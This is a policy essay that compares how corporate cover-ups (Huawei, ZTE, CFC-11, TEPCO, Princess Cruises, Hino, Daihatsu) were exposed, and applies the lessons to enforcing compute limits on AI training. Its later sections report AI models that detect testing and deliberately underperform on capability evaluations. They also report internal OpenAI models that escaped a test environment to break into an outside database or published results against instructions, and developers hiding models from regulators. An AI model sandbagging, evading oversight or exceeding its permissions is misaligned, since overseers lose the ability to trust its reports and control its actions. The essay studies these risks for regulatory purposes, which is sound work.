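Reuters reported in 2012 and 2013 that Skycom had offered an Iranian mobile operator at least €1.3 million of embargoed HP computer equipment in 2010. It also reported that Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, had sat on Skycom's board in 2008 and 2009. The criminal case rests partly on this reporting, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

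Huawei's banks asked questions after the articles appeared. In 2013, Meng met an HSBC banker and gave him a presentation on Huawei's relationship with Skycom. A former HSBC executive testified that her assurances led him to believe the Iranian business was legitimate, according to Bishop's *Ex-HSBC Exec Tells Jury Huawei CFO Vouched For Iran Biz* (2026). HSBC and Standard Chartered kept Huawei as a client after it denied the press reports, according to MLex's *HSBC, StanChart kept Huawei as client after it denied Iran reports*.

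HSBC's own records eventually cast doubt on the denials. World Journal's Chinese-language report on the trial, *華為被控隱瞞與伊朗業務往來 前匯豐高層作證這麼說…*, covers the testimony of Ralph Nash, a former HSBC compliance executive. He said the bank noticed in 2016 that Huawei was using agents to make dollar payments to staff and contractors in Iran and other sanctioned countries. HSBC demanded a written promise to stop, which Huawei did not sign until mid-2017. The bank then decided to end the relationship and told Huawei in August 2017.

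HSBC had found payments that should have worried all of Huawei's lenders, but it did not share this information, and other banks did not learn why it had dropped Huawei. A former BNP Paribas banker told the jury that Huawei had spoken of moving business away from HSBC but never mentioned that HSBC had ended the relationship. Nash agreed that HSBC would have answered "no comment" if another bank had asked.

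Canadian police arrested Meng in December 2018 at the request of the United States. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, she accepted a statement of facts, and a judge dismissed the charges against her the next year. She conceded that Skycom paid roughly $100 million through the US financial system from 2010 to 2014, including $7.5 million for contractors in Iran, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US jury convicts Huawei in fraud and trade secrets case*. She also admitted misrepresenting Huawei's control of Skycom to HSBC. A former FBI agent read her statement aloud at Huawei's trial, according to MLex's *US jury hears Huawei finance chief's bank fraud admission at company's trial*.

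That trial began in September 2026. On 24 November the jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that Huawei had operated as a criminal enterprise. The judge will sentence Huawei on 14 September 2027, according to The Business Times' *Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026). The jury also convicted three Huawei subsidiaries, but only on the trade-secret charge and a related wire fraud charge, according to The Blaze's *Chinese tech giant federally convicted of defrauding US* (2026).

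| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meng's statements to HSBC about Skycom were false | Meng admitted this |
| About $100 million in Skycom transactions cleared through the United States | Meng admitted this |
| Huawei defrauded banks and violated the sanctions on Iran | The jury convicted Huawei, which denies the charges and expects to appeal |
| Huawei helped Iran to monitor protests and internet use | Prosecutors allege this, and Huawei denies wrongdoing |
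| Huawei conspired to obstruct the investigation | The jury acquitted Huawei |
| The banks knew about the Iranian business and accepted the risk | Huawei argued this in its defence |

Huawei's lawyers showed the jury many documents suggesting that the banks knew about the company's dealings in Iran, as Bishop reported in *Huawei's Iran Dealings Were No Secret To Banks, Jury Hears* (2026). If some bankers knew, Skycom hid less than prosecutors claim. The jury still found bank fraud, but the verdict does not establish which statements deceived which bankers.

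Huawei's acquittal on obstruction limits the comparison with ZTE. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury Huawei's leaders had tried to interfere with the criminal investigation, but the jury was not convinced. Of the two companies, only ZTE has been shown to have concealed its conduct throughout an investigation.

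### What exposed the two companies

Journalists used documents to expose both companies before any authority had charged either one, but the reports did not stop either company for good. ZTE resumed its sales to Iran within about two years, and Huawei kept its main banks by denying the reports. Journalists could not compel anyone to answer questions about the documents they published, such as a packing list.

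The most damaging evidence came from records that the companies could not control. ZTE's team could remove sales data from its own databases, but Reuters already had a packing list. HSBC kept its own records of the payments, whatever Huawei chose to tell it. The nearest equivalents for a covert training run would be records held by chip suppliers, electricity companies and banks.

Searches of electronic devices also contributed. US border officers can generally examine a traveller's devices without a warrant. In the *U.S. v. Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd. et al* (2019) indictment, prosecutors allege that Meng arrived at a New York airport in early 2014 with a device that still held traces of an apparently deleted file of talking points about Skycom. The FBI copied a laptop from ZTE's American subsidiary in 2012. Regulators cannot rely on these searches because they depend on someone carrying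 the right file into the country.

At least one insider, Ashley Yablon, also helped investigators. He was then general counsel of ZTE's American subsidiary, and in 2012 he told the FBI about discussions inside the company on how to cover up the Iranian sales, according to an FBI affidavit that the website The Smoking Gun published that July. He could not have reported the second phase in the same way, because senior managers in China ran it and even the lawyers who represented the company there did not know about it.

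### The part played by the home state

Both companies were based in China and broke American rules. The Chinese government never adopted the US sanctions as its own law and had no duty to enforce them. Nothing in ZTE's plea papers suggests that a Chinese authority investigated the sales.

ZTE's location in China did more to limit the investigation than to keep the original scheme secret. The first phase of the scheme came to light after 26 months, while Volkswagen's software, which also broke rules in its home market, stayed hidden for years longer. But the FBI could search only ZTE's American offices. For the records in Shenzhen, prosecutors depended on lawyers and accountants whom ZTE had hired and was able to deceive. Goodson and Lincy also note that ZTE's largest shareholder was a state-owned enterprise, and that the plea agreement allowed the company to withhold documents that the Chinese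 government considered state secrets.

The United States made up for this with economic pressure. ZTE could not operate without American components, so a 2018 export ban forced it to accept new management within three months. The same kind of pressure worked less well on Huawei, which Washington put on a trade blacklist in 2019. Huawei moved into other businesses and became central to China's AI industry, and experts told Reuters that the criminal case had not undermined it. Beijing has condemned the prosecution as part of a campaign against Chinese technology. The verdict has not yet caused a serious rift between the two governments, according to Al-Monitor's *What’s at stake for Huawei after US conviction* (2026).

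A limit on AI training would be easier to enforce against a domestic developer, because courts could order searches of its data centres and question its staff. The ZTE case more closely resembles a limit that one country imposes on developers in another, such as the US rule of November 2026 on supplying chips to foreign data centres. A developer barred from buying chips could have another company buy them. The regulator would then need either cooperation from the developer's home government or control over something the developer cannot do without. Huawei's recovery suggests that such control can weaken within a few years.

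## Case records of hidden production compared with hidden product features

Volkswagen's software was a hidden product feature, in cars that anyone could test, while ZTE's illegal shipments were hidden production. We might expect outsiders with instruments to expose hidden product features, and hidden production to stay hidden until an insider talks. Four more cases test that expectation, involving a banned gas, a nuclear operator's inspection records, a cruise ship's waste and an illegal sale of machine tools.

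### Banned CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam expand. It damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required countries to phase out its production by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but scientists expected emissions to keep falling as less gas remained in the foam.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that emissions had risen instead. Measurements by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration at remote sites around the world showed that the gas's concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50 per cent, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory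 in Hawaii, autumn air samples rich in CFC-11 now also contained more of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Wind calculations traced those samples to eastern Asia.

The researchers estimated from these measurements that annual emissions had increased by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, while countries were reporting almost no production. They warned that changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent increase. They thought emissions from demolished buildings and accidental production were too small to explain the rise, so they concluded by elimination that unreported new production was the likely explanation, without identifying any factory.

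The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for the factories by contacting 25 Chinese foam makers and suppliers through online trading platforms, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded that using CFC-11 was common across the industry. By 25 June 2018, about a month after the atmospheric study, UN Environment (2018) was citing investigations by the EIA and the New York Times that pointed to eight factories in China.

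A second atmospheric study, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019), narrowed down the location by using stations closer to the source. Caixin reports that the researchers attributed 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They estimated that the region emitted an extra 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000. They could not locate the sources more precisely than by province.

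China's environment ministry disputed the scale of CFC-11 use. Its inspectors had found the chemical at only 10 of 1,172 firms, less than 1 per cent, while 86 per cent of the firms that replied to the EIA admitted using it. Neither group was a random sample. The EIA approached firms through trading platforms and heard only from those willing to reply. But staff at a Hebei factory told the EIA that they received warnings of inspections and hid their materials, which would make the official figure too low. A Chinese chemist raised a better objection. Foam releases its gas slowly, so 7,000 tonnes of emissions would imply perhaps 70,000 tonnes of use a year, and he doubted the market could absorb that much.

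Inspectors had caught individual producers before 2018, including a Shandong company that had made 1,102 tonnes in less than a year, ending in October 2012. But they missed the size of the whole trade. It stayed hidden for about five years, from the rise in emissions to the first paper, even though the monitoring stations were running throughout. The scientists needed several years of data to tell a new source from ordinary variation.

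Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) found that the region's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level in 2019. The timing suggests that exposure and the enforcement that followed worked, though the measurements cannot show which of the two led producers to stop.

### Tokyo Electric's inspection records

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran 17 nuclear reactors at three sites. Its staff and contractors inspected the reactors for cracks, and the regulator relied largely on the company's reports, which in some cases left the cracks out.

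TEPCO's own list of cases describes how the company concealed damage. Some English-language inspection reports mentioned signs of cracks that the Japanese versions omitted. In 1989, an inspection found cracks in a steam dryer, which removes water from steam. TEPCO reported only the serious ones and gave a false date for their discovery. Workers repaired three other cracks by underwater welding, and TEPCO kept no record of the repair.

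The exposure began in July 2000, when an engineer who had worked for General Electric's Japanese inspection business wrote to the trade ministry, according to *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* in Nuke Info Tokyo, a citizens' group newsletter. The public did not learn of the matter until 29 August 2002.

Much of that delay came from how the regulator handled the report. It gave the engineer's name to TEPCO in late 2000, according to unnamed sources in The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). It also asked TEPCO to check the allegations itself. TEPCO's timeline shows that when the ministry asked about one allegation, a missing Allen wrench, it asked about reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. General Electric confirmed only in May 2002 that the incident had happened at reactor 3. Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement*, also citing unnamed sources, reports that the regulator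 could not at first confirm the engineer's claims because TEPCO had destroyed inspection records and repaired the equipment. But the regulator kept in touch with him, and he pointed it to another case. The ministry reportedly did not contact General Electric until November 2001, although the company held its own records of the inspections.

Published counts of the affected reactors differ. Nuke Info Tokyo gives 13 of the 17 reactors, while the trade publication NS Energy counted 29 suspect repair records at eight reactors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector* reported that the company's president and several other executives resigned. None of these accounts establishes how many employees knew.

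The engineer did not expose everything, either. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reports that in January 2007, after a request from the ministry, TEPCO admitted falsifying data on nearly 200 occasions between 1977 and 2002. The oldest falsifications had stayed hidden for about 30 years, and the company was likely to escape punishment because the legal deadline had passed. An investigator relying on what was known in 2002 would have dated the start of the misconduct about a decade too late.

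### The Caribbean Princess's oily waste

Ships' engine rooms collect oily water, which international rules allow ships to discharge only after equipment has reduced the oil to less than 15 parts per million. On the cruise ship Caribbean Princess, engineers pumped untreated water overboard through a bypass, which sailors call a "magic pipe". According to the US Department of Justice's plea agreement with the owner, Princess Cruise Lines, the illegal discharges began in 2005, a year after the ship entered service.

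The ship had unusually thorough monitoring. Three separate meters checked the oil content, and the last, in a locked metal cage, also recorded the volume discharged. The engineers filled some of the meters with distilled water. The cage's seal protected the last meter from tampering, but the engineers still controlled the water that reached it. They ran clean seawater through it while oily water left by the bypass, so that the electronic record showed a legal discharge of a matching volume.

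In August 2013 a newly hired engineer, on his second three-month contract, photographed and filmed the pipe. He also photographed a control-room screen showing water leaving a storage tank faster than the treatment equipment could process it. He resigned, left the ship at Southampton and gave the evidence to the British coastguard agency. Its inspectors boarded the ship on 28 August, within days of the discharge he had reported.

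A surveyor who was on board for unrelated reasons warned the ship's officers. They removed the pipe and told the crew to lie. The chief engineer also held a sham meeting in the control room so that a recording device would capture it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*. The cover-up failed because another engineer had photographed the pipe while it was in place. In March 2014, investigators found an older connection that witnesses had described, still full of black oil.

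The discharges went on for eight years. At least two chief engineers, several other senior engineers and some of the crew knew about them. Princess reported no such pipe on its other ships to investigators, but the investigation found other illegal practices on four of them. Princess paid $40 million and accepted five years' probation with outside auditors. According to the US Department of Justice, it later pleaded guilty to a second violation of that probation, admitting that its internal investigators were not allowed to decide the scope of their inquiries and that management had delayed their drafts. A regulator that relies on a firm's internal investigators therefore needs to know who controls them.

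### Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to sell the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Japan and its Western allies had agreed not to export such machines to communist states. Toshiba Machine got them past Japanese export controls by describing them as a simpler model, and deliveries began in late 1982.

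In December 1985 an employee of Wako Koeki, a small trading company that had helped arrange the sale, wrote about it to CoCom, the Paris committee that coordinated the allies' export controls. The sale had stayed secret for about three years after the first delivery. The Japanese trade ministry questioned the companies and initially accepted their denials. Japanese police made arrests only in 1987, more than a year after the letter, following pressure from the United States.

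Outside measurement would have helped little here. American officials later argued that the milling machines had made Soviet submarines quieter, a change a navy can detect by listening. But submarines can become quieter for many reasons, and a navy could not tell from the sound of a propeller which firm had sold the machine.

### Whether the method of exposure follows the type of violation

The durations below run from the earliest known violation to the first report or published measurement. The CFC-11 duration starts instead with the rise in emissions, and the Volkswagen duration ends with an employee's disclosure.

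| Case | Where the violation was | Time hidden | Known insiders | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Cars on sale | About 9 years, or 6 from the first sales year | Dozens by 2015 | Road tests, then pressure from regulators and an employee's admission |
| CFC-11 | Chemical and foam factories | About 5 years | Unknown, at many firms | Air measurements, then undercover enquiries |
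| Tokyo Electric | Inspection records | About 11 years for the 1989 case, up to 30 for others | Unknown, including contractors' staff | A contractor's engineer, and for others a search requested by the ministry |
| Princess | A ship's engine room | 8 years | At least two chief engineers and other crew | A newly hired engineer |
| Toshiba Machine | Export documents | About 3 years | Unknown, at several firms | A trading-company employee |

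Tokyo Electric, Princess and Toshiba Machine fit the expectation that insiders expose hidden production, but CFC-11 does not. Its producers worked in small underground factories, and no insider is known to have revealed the scale of the trade. Scientists detected the production when the gas drifted across the Pacific to instruments they had set up long before to monitor the ozone layer's recovery.

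Volkswagen fits this distinction only partly, because the road tests raised a suspicion that the company resisted for 17 months. The CFC-11 case is also hard to classify, because the gas used in production remained detectable in the foam. In November 2018 the EIA published laboratory tests of foam samples from three Chinese companies, and all the samples contained CFC-11. Buyers could have run the same test years earlier, but nobody seems to have had a reason to until the air measurements appeared.

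These five cases suggest that detection depends less on the type of violation than on whether it leaves a trace outside the firm's control and whether somebody is already measuring that trace. Car exhaust and CFC-11 are both such traces, but a false inspection record leaves none unless a contractor keeps a copy. The cases cannot establish a rule, because there are only five and all of them were discovered.

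The type of violation matters more after the first suspicion. Volkswagen could not quietly take back more than half a million American cars, so the evidence remained available to anyone with the right equipment. Firms that hide production usually hold the evidence themselves. After warnings from an official's leak, a surveyor's presence and a tip about an inspection, respectively, TEPCO repaired the parts in question, the ship's officers removed their pipe, and the Hebei factory hid its chemicals. The regulator's best protection was evidence that someone had copied or recorded before the firm knew of any inquiry.

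### What a released model reveals about its training

Once a developer releases an AI model, outsiders can question it and score its answers. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, outsiders can download and examine them. But a compute threshold limits how much computation the developer uses to train the model, and testers who measure the model's abilities still have to work out that amount. With a car, testers can measure an emissions violation directly from the exhaust.

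The weights provide part of the answer. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four to correct the weights afterwards. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, and N then counts only that fraction.)

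Anyone with the file can find the number of weights, N, but the file does not record the number of training tokens, D. Suppose a developer publishes a model with 100 billion weights and says it was trained on 8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under a limit of 10²⁵. If the developer actually used 25 trillion tokens, the run took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and broke the limit, but the model would have the same size and shape.

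Size is better evidence of whether a model exceeded the limit when the model is very large. A model that uses 2 trillion weights on every token would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after only about 830 billion tokens, one-twentieth of what the 100-billion-weight model would need. If such a model performed well, a claim that it had stayed under the limit would be hard to believe. A violator that planned to publish its weights could avoid this problem by training a smaller model on more text. The formula also leaves out much of the reinforcement learning that developers now add after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed.

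Most developers of the most capable models keep the weights private, so outsiders have to judge a model by its performance. They can estimate its training compute by comparing its scores with those of models whose training compute is known. But methods improve, so the same score needs less compute each year, as Scher and colleagues pointed out in 2025. If the requirement fell to a third of its previous level each year, for example, a developer could match a two-year-old model that took 10²⁵ FLOP with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can also raise a model's scores without a matching increase in its training compute, by training it on a stronger model's answers or letting it compute for longer before it answers.

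A high score is therefore weak evidence of a breach unless it far exceeds anything rivals achieve under the same limit. Even then, the developer could attribute the score to a secret improvement in its methods, much as Volkswagen blamed technical faults. The regulator would have grounds to demand the training records, but not yet proof of a breach.

An AI model's test scores can also mislead. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) extends the term "defeat device" from cars to AI models that behave differently when tested. In April 2025, for example, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, but released a different version. LMArena acknowledged the discrepancy within days, which was possible because outsiders had access to both versions.

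That case made a model look better than it was, whereas a developer hiding an illegally large training run would want its model to look less capable than it is. Ferrara cites experiments in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both from earlier generations, deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general competence. Models can also often detect that they are being tested. In a 2025 study that Ferrara cites, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on this ability, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Ferrara proposes varying one possible cue at a time, such as the format of a question or signs of monitoring, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

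A regulator that found such a change would know that the ordinary test scores were unreliable. Ferrara argues that training alone can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it, so the finding would not prove that the developer had cheated. Volkswagen's software was clearer evidence of intent, because engineers had to write the code that recognised the test.

### A violator could release a weaker model or none

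All of these methods assume that the developer releases the model it wants to hide. It could instead keep that model for its own staff and sell a smaller one that complies with the limit. Outsiders could then test the smaller model thoroughly and get correct results, but they would learn little about the hidden one. If the hidden model had helped to train the smaller one, the smaller one might seem surprisingly good for its size, though clever training methods could also explain that.

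*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for licensing large training runs, lists five obstacles to its scheme, the first of which is unapproved use of a model, for instance inside the firm.

Volkswagen had to sell its cars to profit from its fraud, but an AI developer could benefit from an illegal model without releasing it. The developer could use the model to write software, run experiments and build its next, legal model. Hiding the model would mean giving up direct sales, but the developer would still get a return on the hundreds of millions of dollars it can spend on a training run. This has become more feasible as developers have found more uses for their own models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported in July 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI had increased the share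 of its computing power devoted to internal AI coding a hundredfold in six months.

Existing law gives outsiders little view of such use. California requires the largest developers to send the state reports, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. The reports are private, and the law sets no minimum standard for their contents. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the campaign group Secure AI Project, told Transformer that there was "no way to know from the outside" what they contained.

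Still, an unreleased model can sometimes be detected. Transformer describes two incidents in which internal OpenAI models acted outside the company. In one, models escaped from a test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI tools. In the other, a model violated instructions by publishing its test results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Like the drifting CFC-11, these actions left traces on systems the developer did not control. But regulators cannot count on such accidents, and the traces would show that a capable model existed without revealing how much compute had trained it.

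If a developer releases nothing, a regulator has to look for the training run itself, through insiders, other companies' records, or physical evidence such as power use, chip purchases and satellite images. The CFC-11 case suggests that physical evidence can expose hidden production, but such evidence would be harder to interpret for AI. CFC-11 had almost no legal source apart from old stock, so an unexplained increase was suspicious in itself. Data centres routinely use chips and electricity for lawful work, and an illegal training run would look much the same from a distance.

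## Investigations and experiments on why firms break rules deliberately

A developer that could hide an oversized model and profit from it would still have to decide to train it. Economists treat such a decision as a calculation of costs and benefits. But investigators who have questioned the staff of firms that cheated usually report that employees gradually came to break the rules under pressure, and that nobody seems to have worked out the likely penalty beforehand.

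### What a calculating firm would do

The American economist Gary Becker set out the calculation in 1968, in an essay called *Crime and Punishment*. In its simplest form, a firm breaks a rule when

G > p × F

where G is the gain from the violation, p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the firm, and F is what the punishment costs it. To deter the firm, F must be larger than G ÷ p. If a regulator catches one violator in four, for example, the penalty has to exceed four times the gain.

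A hypothetical developer has a turnover of $20 billion a year and operates in a country that caps training compute. It believes that a model above the cap would raise its chance of dominating the market from 30 to 40 per cent, and that dominance would bring $40 billion in profit. Cheating would therefore raise its expected profit, before any penalty, by 10 per cent of $40 billion, or $4 billion. The developer estimates a 25 per cent risk of punishment.

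Suppose a firm with a turnover of $20 billion can gain an advantage worth $4 billion by breaking a rule, and has a one in four chance of being fined. If the maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, as it is for model providers under the EU's AI Act, the firm would pay at most $600 million, and its expected fine would be at most $150 million. To deter the firm, the fine would have to exceed $16 billion, or 80 per cent of its turnover. Better detection alone would not deter it, because even a certain fine of $600 million is far less than the $4 billion it would gain.

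Other penalties change the result. The table assumes that the regulator finds the model before the firm earns anything from it and that a one-year sales ban costs the firm $12 billion.

| Punishment | Cost to the firm | Expected cost at a 25% risk | Expected cost at a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $0.6 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Fine and deletion of the model | $4.6 billion | $1.15 billion | $2.3 billion |
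| Fine, deletion and a one-year sales ban | $16.6 billion | $4.15 billion | $8.3 billion |

Only the sales ban raises the expected cost above $4 billion. The export ban that stopped ZTE's main operations in 2018 was a penalty of this kind. Deleting the model works less well the later it happens, because a firm that has used it for three years has already taken much of the gain. Delay also weakens a fine, since a firm that discounts future costs at 15 per cent a year gives a fine due in five years about half the weight of one due today.

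Becker's formula treats the firm as one person, but managers decide whether to break the rule and shareholders pay the fine. A manager whose career depends on the next model may accept a risk that the shareholders would refuse. The manager would serve any prison sentence personally, so the 20-year maximum in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could matter more than any fine.

The court records contain some evidence of firms weighing penalties against gains, as in Becker's model, but at Volkswagen it came late. The company's task force told a supervisor the likely fine per car in April 2014, about eight years after the conspiracy began. ZTE's executives fit the model more closely. They resumed sales to Iran during a criminal investigation, when they faced contractual penalties for staying out.

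### Targets, deadlines and bad news at Hino and Daihatsu

Hino Motors, Toyota's truck-making subsidiary, admitted in March 2022 that it had falsified engine data. It appointed a committee of outside experts, who interviewed 101 people. According to the committee's summary (2022), the fuel-economy fraud began with a tax break. From the 2006 fiscal year, the Japanese government cut the tax on heavy vehicles that already met its 2015 fuel-economy target. In November 2005, a former executive who had stayed on as a technical adviser prompted Hino to decide that its large engines should qualify.

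The engineers were far short of the target, but executives kept insisting on it. In late December, the engineers told two of the executives that they expected to reach it. In April 2006, testing department staff changed a fuel-flow calibration value in their own favour, and the engine met its declared figure.

According to Hino's disclosure to the stock exchange (2022), the company relied on that false result when it developed later engines, assuming that the first had met the standard. The engineers on those models therefore had to make up a shortfall that the recorded figures did not show. The first engine's real fuel economy was 4.9 per cent worse than declared, and in later projects the gap reached 9.2 per cent.

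The committee found that employees could not tell their superiors that something was impossible. Anyone who pointed out a problem could be left to solve it without help from other departments. The testing department also had a conflict of interest, because it both developed engines and ran the tests that certified them.

Hino cheated on emissions as well. The law requires an engine to stay within the limit as it ages, so manufacturers run it for a long time, measure its exhaust at set points and extrapolate. For one industrial engine in 2017, staff should have used readings from three points up to 2,000 hours to predict emissions at 8,000. Instead, they took eight readings at 1,000 hours, all around 0.22 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, assigned them to the three points and altered the dates. This made emissions appear to barely rise as the engine aged. The first real reading at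 2,000 hours was 1.008, two and a half times the limit of 0.4. After staff replaced a sensor, the readings fell to about 0.30 to 0.34. These were within the limit, but a straight line from 0.22 through them would cross it long before 8,000 hours.

In April 2016, after another carmaker's fuel scandal, the transport ministry asked manufacturers to check their past tests. Hino replied that it had found nothing improper. To answer the ministry, staff had forged new data where the old data were missing or did not match Hino's applications. The deception lasted almost six more years. In 2025 an American court fined Hino about $522 million and ordered it to forfeit $1.09 billion, according to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026).

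Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, had a similar problem with crash and other safety tests. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reports that an outside panel found 174 irregularities, covering 64 models and three engines. Fortune (2023) reported that the oldest dated from 1989 and that they became more frequent from 2014. In some crash tests, a timer triggered the airbags when a sensor should have.

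The panel's chair, Makoto Kaiami, told reporters that staff were under intense pressure to pass crash tests on the first attempt, so that the company would destroy fewer cars. Daily Sabah quotes him describing the mindset as "No failure can be forgiven". He also said that staff could not report problems to their superiors, according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*.

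Most of this cheating saved time without making the cars themselves illegal. Japan's transport ministry listed 142 violations in December 2023, and Daihatsu said its own checks had found that in all but one, the car met the standard or the declared figures were accurate. Employees who believe a car is safe can tell themselves that a faked test is only a shortcut. That excuse is harder to use for breaking a compute cap, because the extra computation is itself the violation, though engineers who consider the cap pointless might still find another excuse.

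### Who decided, and how the breach became routine

Volkswagen's engineers also started with an engine that could not satisfy both its customers and the emissions limit, and their superiors overruled those who objected. Supervisors at Volkswagen approved the cheating, whereas at the Japanese firms the decision seems to have come from lower down. An expert panel convened by the transport ministry (2024) reviewed the scandals at Daihatsu, Toyota Industries and other manufacturers, and found no case in which managers had told staff to cheat. Employees falsified tests because everyone treated the sales date as fixed and nobody could safely ask for more time. At Toyota Industries, planners had set the schedule by working backwards from the intended start of production. A law that punished only people who gave illegal orders would punish no one at such a firm.

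The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at NASA and its contractor saw damage to the rocket boosters' seals on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle returned safely, they came to accept a little more damage. Vaughan argued that they had not knowingly broken the rules, because they had gradually changed what counted as normal. Her idea explains how Hino's staff could keep adjusting the same calibration value for years. It explains the first adjustment less well, since whoever made it knew the true reading was different.

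These investigations examine only firms that cheated. Investigators find impossible targets and frightened staff and conclude that these were the causes, but many honest firms have tight deadlines too, and their employees aren't interviewed. "Culture" is also a convenient explanation for a company, because it spreads the blame. The ministry came closer to a comparison in 2024, when it ordered 85 vehicle and parts makers to examine their own applications and five reported misconduct. Five is a minimum, because companies' own reports can be incomplete. Toyota told the ministry in July that it had found nothing beyond the seven models it had already reported, and inspectors then found violations in seven more.

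The calculating firm and the pressured firm are not entirely separate, either. Daihatsu's panel wrote that even if staff cheated, "they would not be detected", as Manila Bulletin's *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests* (2023) reports. In Becker's terms, p was close to zero for the person holding the test sheet. Deka and Sarkar reach a similar conclusion from 13 certification scandals. Routine checks of documents exposed none of them, while seven came out through the companies' own reports, some of them under orders to investigate. (Deka and Sarkar work for a firm that develops compliance software, so they have an interest in showing that existing checks fail.)

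Japan had already tightened its audits and penalties after scandals in 2016, 2017 and 2022. The ministry's panel concluded that executives still had not understood the risk of misconduct in certification, and penalties cannot deter managers who never think about them. It is hard to judge how much the reforms achieved, because many of the violations discovered later had begun before the reforms.

### Experiments on targets, partners and competition

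Experiments can separate causes that investigators find occurring together. In 2004 the management researchers Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma published a study in which students made words from sets of letters and then marked their own work. The researchers told some students to do their best and gave others a target of nine words a round. Students who missed a target overstated their results more often than those told to do their best, even when reaching the target earned them no money. They were especially likely to lie when they had just missed the target.

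Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi tested dishonesty in pairs in 2015. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player heard the report, then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player received that number in euros, so two reported sixes paid each player €6. Honest players would match about 17 per cent of the time. These pairs reported a match in about 82 per cent of rounds, compared with about 55 per cent when one person made both rolls alone. A shared reward made people more willing to lie, which is worrying for a regulator that relies on colleagues to restrain one another.

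Other evidence points towards honesty. A 2019 paper by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 experiments, with more than 44,000 participants, in which people could lie for money without being caught. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have made by lying. Becker's formula, applied strictly, predicts that they would have taken all of it.

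In a 2013 paper, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied the effect of competition using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 private inspection stations in New York State. The state limited what stations could charge, so they could not compete freely on price, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed. Stations with more local rivals passed more cars. These stations were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which plausibly explains their leniency.

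A laboratory experiment can show that a target or a partner causes some people to lie, because researchers assign these conditions at random. It cannot measure how often companies cheat. Participants don't risk prison or their careers, they harm nobody they can see, and they don't have to maintain the lie for years in front of colleagues who might report it. The New York study covers real firms with licences to lose, but the researchers could not assign competitors at random, so some other difference between areas with many competitors and areas with few might explain part of the pattern. An inspection station's customers also want the illegal service itself, whereas an AI developer's customers want a capable model, and few would ask how much compute went into it.

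### Which pressures AI developers face

Competition is the easiest of these pressures to document, because the companies describe it themselves. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This was a public change to a voluntary policy, so it isn't evidence of concealment, but it does suggest that a developer may abandon a limit when its rivals are close behind. A developer in that position could not rewrite a legal cap, so it would have to comply, lobby or cheat.

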